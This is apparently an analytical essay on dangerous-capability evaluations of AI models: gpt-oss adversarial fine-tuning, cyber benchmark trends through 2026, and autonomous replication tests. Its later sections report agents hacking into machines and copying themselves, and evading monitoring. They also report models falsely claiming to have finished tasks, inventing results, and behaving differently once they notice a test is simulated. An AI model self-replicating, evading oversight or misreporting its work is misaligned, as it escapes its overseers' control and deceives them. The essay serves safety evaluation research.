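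The threshold for danger was the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared their results mainly with those of o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both domains.

#### Biology

For biology, the researchers used practice material from public and internal sources to train the model not to refuse and to use a web browser. Scores on many of the tests rose substantially. On one test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the trained model exceeded the estimated expert score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the removal of refusals. Much of it was therefore elicitation,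 and a reader who saw only the scores before and after training could easily overestimate how much biology the model had learned.

Finding errors in laboratory protocols was harder. The researchers added practice data aimed at this weakness, but the model still fell short of the expert baseline. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help on the one multiple-choice test for which they reported it.

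The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On separate tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was usually the best of the open-weight models, but the researchers had given the others no extra training, so the comparison understates what an adversary could do with those models.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the biology text in several of the datasets for gpt-oss's first stage of training. This made no clear difference when the researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a similarly capable model that had received the full amount. *Deep Ignorance* removed the relevant text much more completely, which probably explains why its models lost so much more. A developer that has only reduced the text on a subject can't assume its model will be ignorant of it.

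#### Cyber security

In the cyber arm, the researchers trained the model on 264 challenges from security competitions, in which players find a hidden piece of text by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software or solving a similar puzzle. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training. Because the model could browse the web, they blocked the sites where they had found solutions.

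The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. The researchers also tested the model on five simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where it had to chain many steps together. No model, including o3, solved any of them without hints.

They then tried several other methods, such as fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts and having the model choose the best of several actions. None added more than four percentage points. Allowing more attempts did help, but they extrapolated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts each. That many would be feasible for an attacker searching public code for weaknesses, but probably not for one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network.

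Wallace and colleagues suggest why cyber scores barely moved when biology scores rose. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped, because the trained model didn't try it in 74% of cases and found useful information in only 4%. Most of the remaining failures were in general skills rather than cyber security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. It had already been trained extensively in these skills, so brief training on security puzzles added little.

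The researchers inferred this explanation from reading the failed attempts and did not test it by training the general skills separately. It is still plausible, and later models' rapid progress on cyber tasks is consistent with it. If it is right, the experiment was good evidence that cyber training alone would not make gpt-oss dangerous, but poor evidence that cyber scores would stay low, because a later model with better general skills could improve without any breakthrough in cyber training.

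#### Limits and outside review

The researchers list several reasons they may have underestimated how capable the model could become. Their training dataset was fairly small and covered the skills unevenly, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and other teams had done better with scaffolds that delegate parts of a task. Adding back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out might have helped more than RL, since some dangerous skills depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Some of the cyber results were also too noisy to distinguish similar models.

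METR, one of the outside groups that reviewed the method before the release, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR had marked six of the 17 as urgent, and it counts five of those as implemented and one as partly addressed. One recommendation led OpenAI to add the practice data on faulty protocols. Another led it to recheck the test of that skill, whose earlier version had overestimated performance. This test mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

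OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the level OpenAI would consider dangerous.

The review was useful but narrow. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could implement within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights. A nondisclosure agreement also required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove one reference to an unpublished draft. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations for improving the model's performance but only two of the six for additional tests, so the review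 strengthens confidence in the training more than in the range of skills tested.

### What makes a failed attempt informative

As in the earlier odds calculation, a failed training run is strong evidence of inability only if the effort was serious. Whether it was serious depends largely on four things.

The evaluator should report the training budget, including compute, data costs and staff time, and compare it with what the relevant outsiders could spend. The shape of the learning curve also matters, as it does for token budgets, because a score that was still rising when the budget ran out is only a lower bound. For RL, the evaluator should also report how often the model succeeded during training, because a run with no successes is a weak test of whether the model could learn.

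Training can fail because the practice tasks leave out a skill that the test requires. The gpt-oss model practised on separate security puzzles and then failed on simulated networks, which require much longer sequences of actions. That is evidence that practice on puzzles didn't carry over to networks, but much weaker evidence about what practice on networks would have done. Before training, an evaluator can list the component skills of the test and check that the training data includes each one.

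Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends comparing the test team's labour and skill with those of the people it represents. A hundred full-time contractors may well match the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but not the whole community of open-source developers. The team also needs people who know the domain, since machine learning specialists may not recognise a good answer or notice that the training data is poor. If the team can't recover the skill hidden in a password-locked model, its failure to elicit an unknown skill is very weak evidence that a model lacks that skill.

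If the held-out test set is small, noise can hide a real improvement, as may have happened with the professional cyber challenges. If the questions can be answered using shortcuts, the score can rise without the model learning anything about the domain. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. When they trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, the scores often went up. They suspect that the false text made the models better at exploiting such shortcuts.

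By these standards, the gpt-oss cyber run was strong on expertise and reasonably strong on budget and held-out tests, but weaker on data coverage. It is evidence that the model would have stayed below o3 after a similar amount of RL on similar puzzles, but not that it would have stayed below o3 if a team had trained it on a large collection of simulated networks.

A model's failure, even on a well-designed test, becomes less informative over time. Once a developer has released a model's weights, outsiders can apply every training method and scaffold that anyone publishes later. Redwood Research notes that no test team can stand in for all future research, and suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve. If a later test goes badly, a developer that has kept the weights secure can still restrict the model, but one that has released them can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

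## Specialised cyber skills, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous barely changed the model's cyber scores. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model OpenAI had evaluated, including models stronger than gpt-oss, was clearly below the company's "High" danger threshold for cyber security. OpenAI reserves that level for a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

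Six months later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that a new model had reached High. Scores had risen, but it is harder to establish how much of the rise came from targeted effort.

Scores had already improved by 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. During 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in security competitions designed mainly for people. Claude often finished in the top quarter, but behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. Anthropic also reported in June 2025 that language models with no cyber fine-tuning could carry out multistage attacks on networks with dozens of hosts if they had a specially designed toolkit. The simulated networks that OpenAI's models had failed on were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but better tools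 might have prevented some of those failures.

Cyber security rated about grade 2 on the earlier checklist in mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both published cyber scores, but according to their later accounts, neither had yet trained a released model specifically to find vulnerabilities. Both had trained heavily for coding, which is closely related.

### Anthropic's small team

Anthropic was the first of the two to announce targeted work. In October 2025, it described the cyber skills of its earlier models as by-products of building generally useful assistants. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small research team worked on improving the model's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and test simulated infrastructure for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware. Anthropic did not publish the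 team's budget or how long it worked, so the size of the effort is hard to estimate precisely.

Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the Cybench challenges when it had ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9%. Anthropic ran 37 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, so the number solved rose from about 13 to about 28.

That is a large gain, but no published comparison separates the team's contribution from general progress. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 differ in much more than cyber training. To isolate the team's effect, Anthropic would have had to train a second version of Sonnet 4.5 without the team's work and test both versions on the same challenges.

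Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, an outside test, provides some indirect evidence. The model improved on its predecessors in nearly all categories and at nearly all levels of difficulty. The challenges covered exploitation, attacks on simulated networks and avoiding detection, as well as finding vulnerabilities. General progress would produce such a broad improvement, but it could also be spillover from the team's defensive work, because understanding why code is unsafe helps someone work out how to attack it.

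Patching was one of the team's targets, but Claude judged only 15% of its own patches to be equivalent to the ones people had written. The true success rate may be higher, since a vulnerability often has several valid repairs. Anthropic gave no figure for an earlier model on this test, so it is impossible to tell whether the team's work helped.

Sonnet 4.5 still failed most of Irregular's hard challenges, and Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Sometimes the model identified several possible solutions, including correct ones, but never tried them. The gpt-oss model had similarly given up on promising approaches too early, and neither problem comes from a lack of security knowledge.

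### OpenAI's first "High" model

The scores of OpenAI's models rose in several steps before the company announced any direct training on vulnerabilities. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (OpenAI, December 2025) reported three sharp jumps on the company's professional competition challenges, which came with the coding models GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said that general advances in its models also produced jumps in specialised domains such as cyber security. It still placed GPT-5.2-Codex below the High level, but had begun planning as though each new model might reach it.

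The next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, followed in February 2026. OpenAI described it as its first model "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities" (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026). If that is accurate, the three earlier jumps happened without such training, and they are the best public evidence that training for coding and general skills raised cyber scores. But OpenAI could still have trained earlier models on competition challenges without training them to find vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

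Better use of an existing model also improved results. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer, asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to analyse a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Simple requests failed, as did a larger number of varied ones. He then guided the model through the ordinary steps of defensive testing, and within a week this work had uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities, which he reported to React's developers. An evaluator who stopped after the first few prompts would have recorded a failure.

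GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber security. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, but OpenAI regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient for High.

The detailed results do not show improvement across the board:

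| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated networks, passed at least once in 16 trials | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on vulnerable web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Irregular's network attack challenges | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular's vulnerability research and exploitation challenges | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular's challenges in avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

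(Irregular ran the two models in different harnesses, so small differences in its three rows mean little.)

The vulnerability scores hardly moved, though they should have risen most if direct training on vulnerabilities had caused most of the improvement. An earlier general-purpose model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, had scored 80% on Irregular's vulnerability challenges, above both coding models. The clear gains came on simulated networks, where a model has to keep a long operation going. OpenAI credits GPT-5.3-Codex with making steady progress through many steps, even with unreliable connections and incomplete information. Those are largely the general skills that gpt-oss had lacked.

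OpenAI's figures for competition challenges are hard to reconcile. Its launch announcement gives 77.6% for the new model and 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, while the system card reports no material change on the professional challenges. The system card counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. The new model may therefore be more reliable on challenges that GPT-5.2-Codex could already solve occasionally, but the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind its figures.

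The High designation also did not require a large improvement on every test. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed High because it was not consistent enough, and OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency. The CVE-Bench score rose from 87% to 90%, which is about three more successes in 102 attempts (34 tasks, three attempts each). A designation is a decision about safeguards, so its date is only a rough guide to when the skill improved.

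GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, another Irregular test, in which a model plans and carries out a multi-stage operation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a score of 29.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that scores from different developers were comparable.

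### AISI's simulated networks and doubling times

AISI's tests are a useful check on the developers' own results because they give models from several companies the same tasks. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level competition challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

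AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then also finished The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that this version is better than GPT-5.5, but models from two companies had now finished a task that no model had finished a few months earlier.

AISI's network is easier to attack than a well-protected real one. It has no active defenders, the model starts with access to it, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended business systems once given access, but that its ability to attack well-defended systems remains uncertain.

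AISI also tracks growth in the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The revision makes a large difference over a year:

growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

The length grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year if it doubles every 8 months, and by about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't yet know whether these results are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

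The trend is unlikely to come from evaluators allowing more tokens per task, because AISI held every model to 2.5 million tokens and used a simple scaffold. Under those conditions, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's task length at only 16 minutes. AISI accepts that the low limit understates what recent models can do, because without the limit they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length.

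The estimates for those models are also uncertain because the suite contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI can't tell at what task length its reliability would begin to fall. AISI also timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The 4.7-month figure is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

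### Industrial control systems and other skills that lagged

In AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, the target is an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs machinery in a plant. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the attack as having seven steps. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model finished The Last Ones but could not finish Cooling Tower.

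AISI warned against concluding from this that models were weak at industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network and never reached a fair test of the industrial parts. Scores for tasks with many steps often have this problem, since one missing skill can keep the total low and hide what the model can do in the later steps.

By May 2026, the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. In June, Epoch AI still listed every other model at zero out of ten. AISI does not explain what changed between the two versions, and it has published nothing to suggest that Anthropic had trained for industrial systems. One model now sometimes completes an attack that none had completed before, so it would be wrong to say that current models can't do such attacks at all. But this was one undefended simulation, which is weak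 evidence about real plants, since they vary a great deal and may have people watching the network.

Models have improved more slowly at avoiding detection, at least in tests with published results. On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 53%, GPT-5.2-Codex 52% and GPT-5.3-Codex 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed the scenario on OpenAI's simulated networks that required getting past defensive monitoring. These results show that a model can get better at long operations without getting better at hiding them, but they cover only a few months and one company's models, so they don't establish a plateau. AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which should make later comparisons more informative.

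### General progress or cyber training

Anthropic attributes the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They argue that whatever makes a model better at patching vulnerabilities also makes it better at exploiting them.

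The change was largest in exploit development, the work of turning a known weakness into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero when it worked alone. In one experiment with vulnerabilities it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

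*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay published four days after the announcement, offers a different explanation. Its author suspects that Anthropic made cyberattacks part of the model's RL training, and that this training produced most of the improvement. Cyber tasks suit RL very well because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The author presents the explanation as a hypothesis and has no inside evidence for it.

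Direct training is a plausible explanation for the jump, because Opus 4.6 already produced an exploit now and then, and by the formula in the previous section that can be enough for RL to build on. But this doesn't show that Anthropic did such training, and Anthropic, which knows how it trained the model, says it didn't.

The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it would keep improving its models' defensive skills. It could have trained Mythos Preview to find and patch vulnerabilities and still say truthfully that it never trained the model to write exploits. The jump in exploits would then be spillover from a related skill that Anthropic had targeted, which is less surprising than spillover from coding in general.

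Several results fit the general explanation. OpenAI's three jumps in 2025 came before its announced training on vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.3-Codex improved most in long operations. Cyber skills have also grown about as fast as software skills. AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time for software tasks has been 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. A common cause would explain the similarity, but developers could also have increased their work on both domains at the same time.

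The jump with Mythos Preview is harder to explain by steady general progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was only 2 to 3 months ahead. Mythos Preview's cyber training may have been different, or the model may have been an unusually large step forward in general. To tell which, we would also need to know how far ahead it was in other domains.

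Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The increase may reflect both a much more capable model, Mythos Preview, and more spending on searches. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for selected organisations to search their software with the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for a search on that scale.

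Some evidence supports this. The security company AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only partial support. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and reported four that weren't real. Either the earlier tools had worked well, or there was little left to find.

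Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget is uncertain. This seems right. It also means that AI models found few vulnerabilities in earlier years partly because people had searched so little, so the low count was a poor measure of what the models could have found.

Progress in general ability and coding probably accounts for most of OpenAI's gains in 2025 and a good part of those in 2026. The cause of the jump in exploit development is still unknown. As with Sonnet 4.5, finding it would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the cyber material and one without. Neither company included such a comparison in its announcements.

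### Why the failed training run was a poor forecast

In the gpt-oss experiment, better elicitation and further training did little to raise the model's low scores, and nothing since has overturned those findings about gpt-oss. But the low scores did not predict the limits of later models, which learned to do much of what no model could do in August 2025.

Any claim that AI will remain incapable of something therefore has to specify the model, the amount of effort and the period. It was reasonable to conclude from OpenAI's experiment that the model tested would stay below High after a seven-figure training effort, at least if the training used similar tasks. The low scores did not justify the broader prediction that AI systems would stay below High for the next year, although they seemed to support it.

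Most of gpt-oss's failed attempts came from weak general skills, which developers were already working hard to improve because coding products depend on them too. This was a reason to expect cyber scores to rise with the next few models, whether or not a developer trained for cyber security. There would have been less reason to expect that if gpt-oss had failed mainly because it lacked specialised knowledge.

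The difference matters for decisions about releasing weights. OpenAI's test supported the view that gpt-oss itself would add little to an attacker's abilities, but it could not show how long openly available models in general would remain weak. In July 2026, AISI reported that an open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter cyber tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on its simulated networks. This put the model 4 to 7 months behind the leading models, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By then, an attacker could download a stronger model instead of trying to improve gpt-oss.

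Cyber security does not prove that targeted effort quickly closes gaps. In the one case where a developer published scores for the same model before and after cyber training, the training made little difference. The best-documented gains came with coding models, before OpenAI's announced training on vulnerabilities. Cyber security was well placed to benefit from work on coding, since attacking and repairing software both require a model to read code, run commands and recover from mistakes. Domains that share fewer skills with coding may benefit much less.

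## Autonomous replication, 2023 to 2026

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains money or computing power and runs copies of itself, without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) set out an early definition for METR. The system has to make money, use it to get more computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. It doesn't have to steal its weights from its developer, because somebody may already have leaked them.

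Other researchers use less demanding definitions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without supervision. An agent could meet that definition without earning any money. Much of the disagreement about whether current models can replicate comes from this difference in definitions.

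Replication is a clear example of an untargeted domain. No customer asks for a model that spreads across the internet, and there is no public sign that a developer has trained one to do so. But most of its parts are ordinary technical work, such as writing code, renting servers and fixing errors, and developers train heavily for that. On the earlier checklist it fits grade 1, training for a neighbouring domain. (Published scores would normally make it grade 2, since they suggest that a developer wants to raise them. Here developers publish them as warnings.)

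### METR's early tests

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. They chose tasks that should be easier than replication, so that a system able to replicate would solve most or all of them. The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts. All nine successes came from four simple tasks: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call through an online service, listing news headlines and looking up a figure on Wikipedia.

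No agent completed any of the three tasks closest to copying itself, which were setting up a language model on a rented server, writing an agent program and making an agent restart automatically. On the restart task, one agent tried to test its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if it had been running on that machine.

The evaluators overrode refusals, so refusals don't explain the low scores. The agents repeated failed actions, invented results and blamed errors on the wrong cause. More than half of one agent's unfinished tasks ended in a loop. Like most of gpt-oss's failures on cyber tasks, these were general weaknesses that developers already had commercial reasons to fix.

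Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate, and that casual users who couldn't fine-tune the models were highly unlikely to get them close. They declined to extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, or even to fine-tuned versions of the same ones. The release version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, which suggested to them that training for other purposes could improve replication skills. The comparison is only suggestive because the pre-release agent also had a shorter memory for the conversation.

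In 2024 METR published a protocol for measuring dangerous autonomy more generally. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with tasks at level L taking between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. The evaluator averages the model's success rate within each level, adds the averages together and converts the total into hours:

horizon in hours = 4^(sum of average success rates) ÷ 60

Suppose a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at levels 0 to 4, and on none above that. The success rates sum to 3.34, and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. METR judged that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even if its developer then scaled it up by a factor of four. METR called this bound very conservative, which was necessary because nobody knew how much a model could improve with further work. The bound doesn't show that today's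 leading models are safe, since METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, although that estimate came from different tasks and a different calculation.

### RepliBench and the rise in scores

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, separately tests four capabilities, identified by working backwards from successful replication: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running out of human control. It divides these into 20 families of tasks, run in a sealed environment with simulated versions of most outside services.

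AISI tested seven frontier models. The best had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only 9 when AISI counted just the hardest version of each. Pass@10 is a generous measure, since a model with only a 6.7% chance of success on each independent attempt would reach 50%.

The models did best when they had a well-defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to obtain model weights protected by realistic security.

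Some of the failures are weak evidence about ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. At least the refusals would count as spurious under METR's rules for sorting failures.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025, so replication scores may have risen because models got better at coding. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, also cites work in which more capable general models got further towards replicating. This is what one would expect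 if the low scores of 2023 mostly reflected weak general skills, though it doesn't establish the cause.

AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. Its tasks are simplified versions of those actions, so the scores may overstate the chance of real replication. The best models also remained weaker at installing copies and keeping them running than at obtaining money and computing power. But AISI may be underestimating the models, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't always build a special scaffold.

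### From component scores to the whole chain

A score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance of replicating, and multiplying the component scores together does not give that chance either.

Suppose replication took five independent steps, and a model had one attempt at each with an 80% chance of success. It would complete all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), even though it looks competent at every step.

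The model might notice a mistake and try again. With one retry at each step, the chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%, and the chance of completing all five rises to 82%. Some mistakes can't be undone, though, because a cloud provider may close the account or an administrator may notice the intrusion. If half of all failures end the run and the model can retry once after the rest, each step succeeds 88% of the time and the whole chain 53%.

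Failures at different steps may also be correlated. If the same 20% of runs fail at all five steps, perhaps because of a bad plan at the start, the other 80% complete the whole task. At the opposite extreme, each run could fail at exactly one step, with the failures spread evenly over the five. The success rate at each step would still be 80%, but no run would complete the task.

| Assumption, with every step at 80% | Chance of completing all five steps |
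|---|---|
| Independent steps, one attempt each | 33% |
| Independent steps, one retry each | 82% |
| The same, but half of failures end the run | 53% |
| Failures always fall in the same runs, no retries | 80% |
| Every run fails at exactly one step, no retries | 0% |

Without retries, five scores of 80% are compatible with any overall result from 0% to 80%. Retries also help less when failures are correlated. A model that failed because it misunderstands how a server works will probably fail again, so the 82% would be too high.

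The scores may not hold in a real attempt, where a replicating system has to start each step from whatever the last one left behind instead of the clean, prepared state a benchmark provides. A half-configured server, for example, could make the next step much harder. The list of components may also be incomplete. Adding a sixth step at 80%, such as staying unnoticed, would reduce the simple product from 33% to 26%.

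Averages can also hide weak steps. A system that scores 100% on four components and 0% on a fifth averages 80%, but it always fails at a task that requires all five. This matters for RepliBench because the models scored so unevenly. A zero rules out replication only if the system can't avoid that step. For example, a system that can't pass an identity check fails if every supplier of computing power requires one, but not if some don't. AISI claims only that, on its own account of what replication requires, a model that can't perform all the tasks probably can't replicate, not that a model that can perform them all could.

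### Tests of the whole chain

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by testing the sequence from start to finish, and several groups have done so in simplified conditions.

A team at Fudan University gave two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, a scaffold with suitable tools and instructions, and told them to copy themselves. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the models produced working copies in 50% and 90% of ten trials, respectively. The title of a later paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), makes a stronger claim.

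*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates that later work as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously, and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. The two results are easier to reconcile than those ratings suggest. The later work tested a few integrated scenarios, while RepliBench tested many separate tasks, and neither showed a system gathering resources, avoiding detection and growing without human help.

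The safety group Palisade Research added break-ins to the test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models had to break into another machine and start a working copy of themselves there. tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći* reports that one Qwen model from Alibaba succeeded in 19% of attempts and a smaller one in 33%. In a longer run, a Qwen model given a single instruction spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

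Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in installing a Qwen model in 81% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. They did not copy themselves because their weights are not public. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to how far such a system would spread, since Claude would carry out only the first step and every later step would depend on a Qwen model.

For something that copies itself, a fairly low success rate can be enough. What matters is how many new copies each copy makes, on average, before it stops running:

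average new copies = attempts per copy × success rate per attempt

A population of copies dies out if each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average, and it can grow if each makes more than one. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need four attempts to average more than one, and at 19% it would need six. These rates come from machines that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. In a defended network, copies would presumably succeed less often and make fewer attempts before being discovered. Still, a 19% success rate, which would make a coding assistant useless, isn't necessarily low enough to keep the population from growing.

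Anthropic published its own experiments on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, as expected from the arithmetic above. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests where Anthropic had removed some security measures.

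In a separate test, one model spread another to all eight machines of a virtual network in four of five trials, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments don't show self-replication. This is a good objection, and it also applies to Palisade's results for Claude and GPT-5.4, but not to the Qwen models that copied themselves.

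Anthropic also forecast that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. According to Mediafax, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Reuters that people should treat the scenario as possible but of unknown likelihood.

By late 2026, at least one model could copy itself from one machine to another. The evidence that any model meets METR's full definition, which includes making money and using it to get more computing power, is much weaker.

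### Obstacles outside the model

Training could remove some of the remaining obstacles. Setting up a server that keeps running, diagnosing errors and sticking to a long plan are general skills, and developers are improving them for other reasons. A low score on these parts is therefore weak evidence of how models will perform a year later.

Other obstacles are outside the model. Banks check identities, cloud companies require payment, and administrators monitor their networks. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly called Palisade's test environments "soft jelly" and pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. Practice at replication can't shrink a model's files, although a developer can train a smaller model.

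Identity checks belong partly in each group. The models failed RepliBench's check largely because they lacked the skill to make good images, and AISI expected scores to improve substantially with newer image generators. But a bank can make its check stricter, and a model that passed the old one may then fail without having become less capable.

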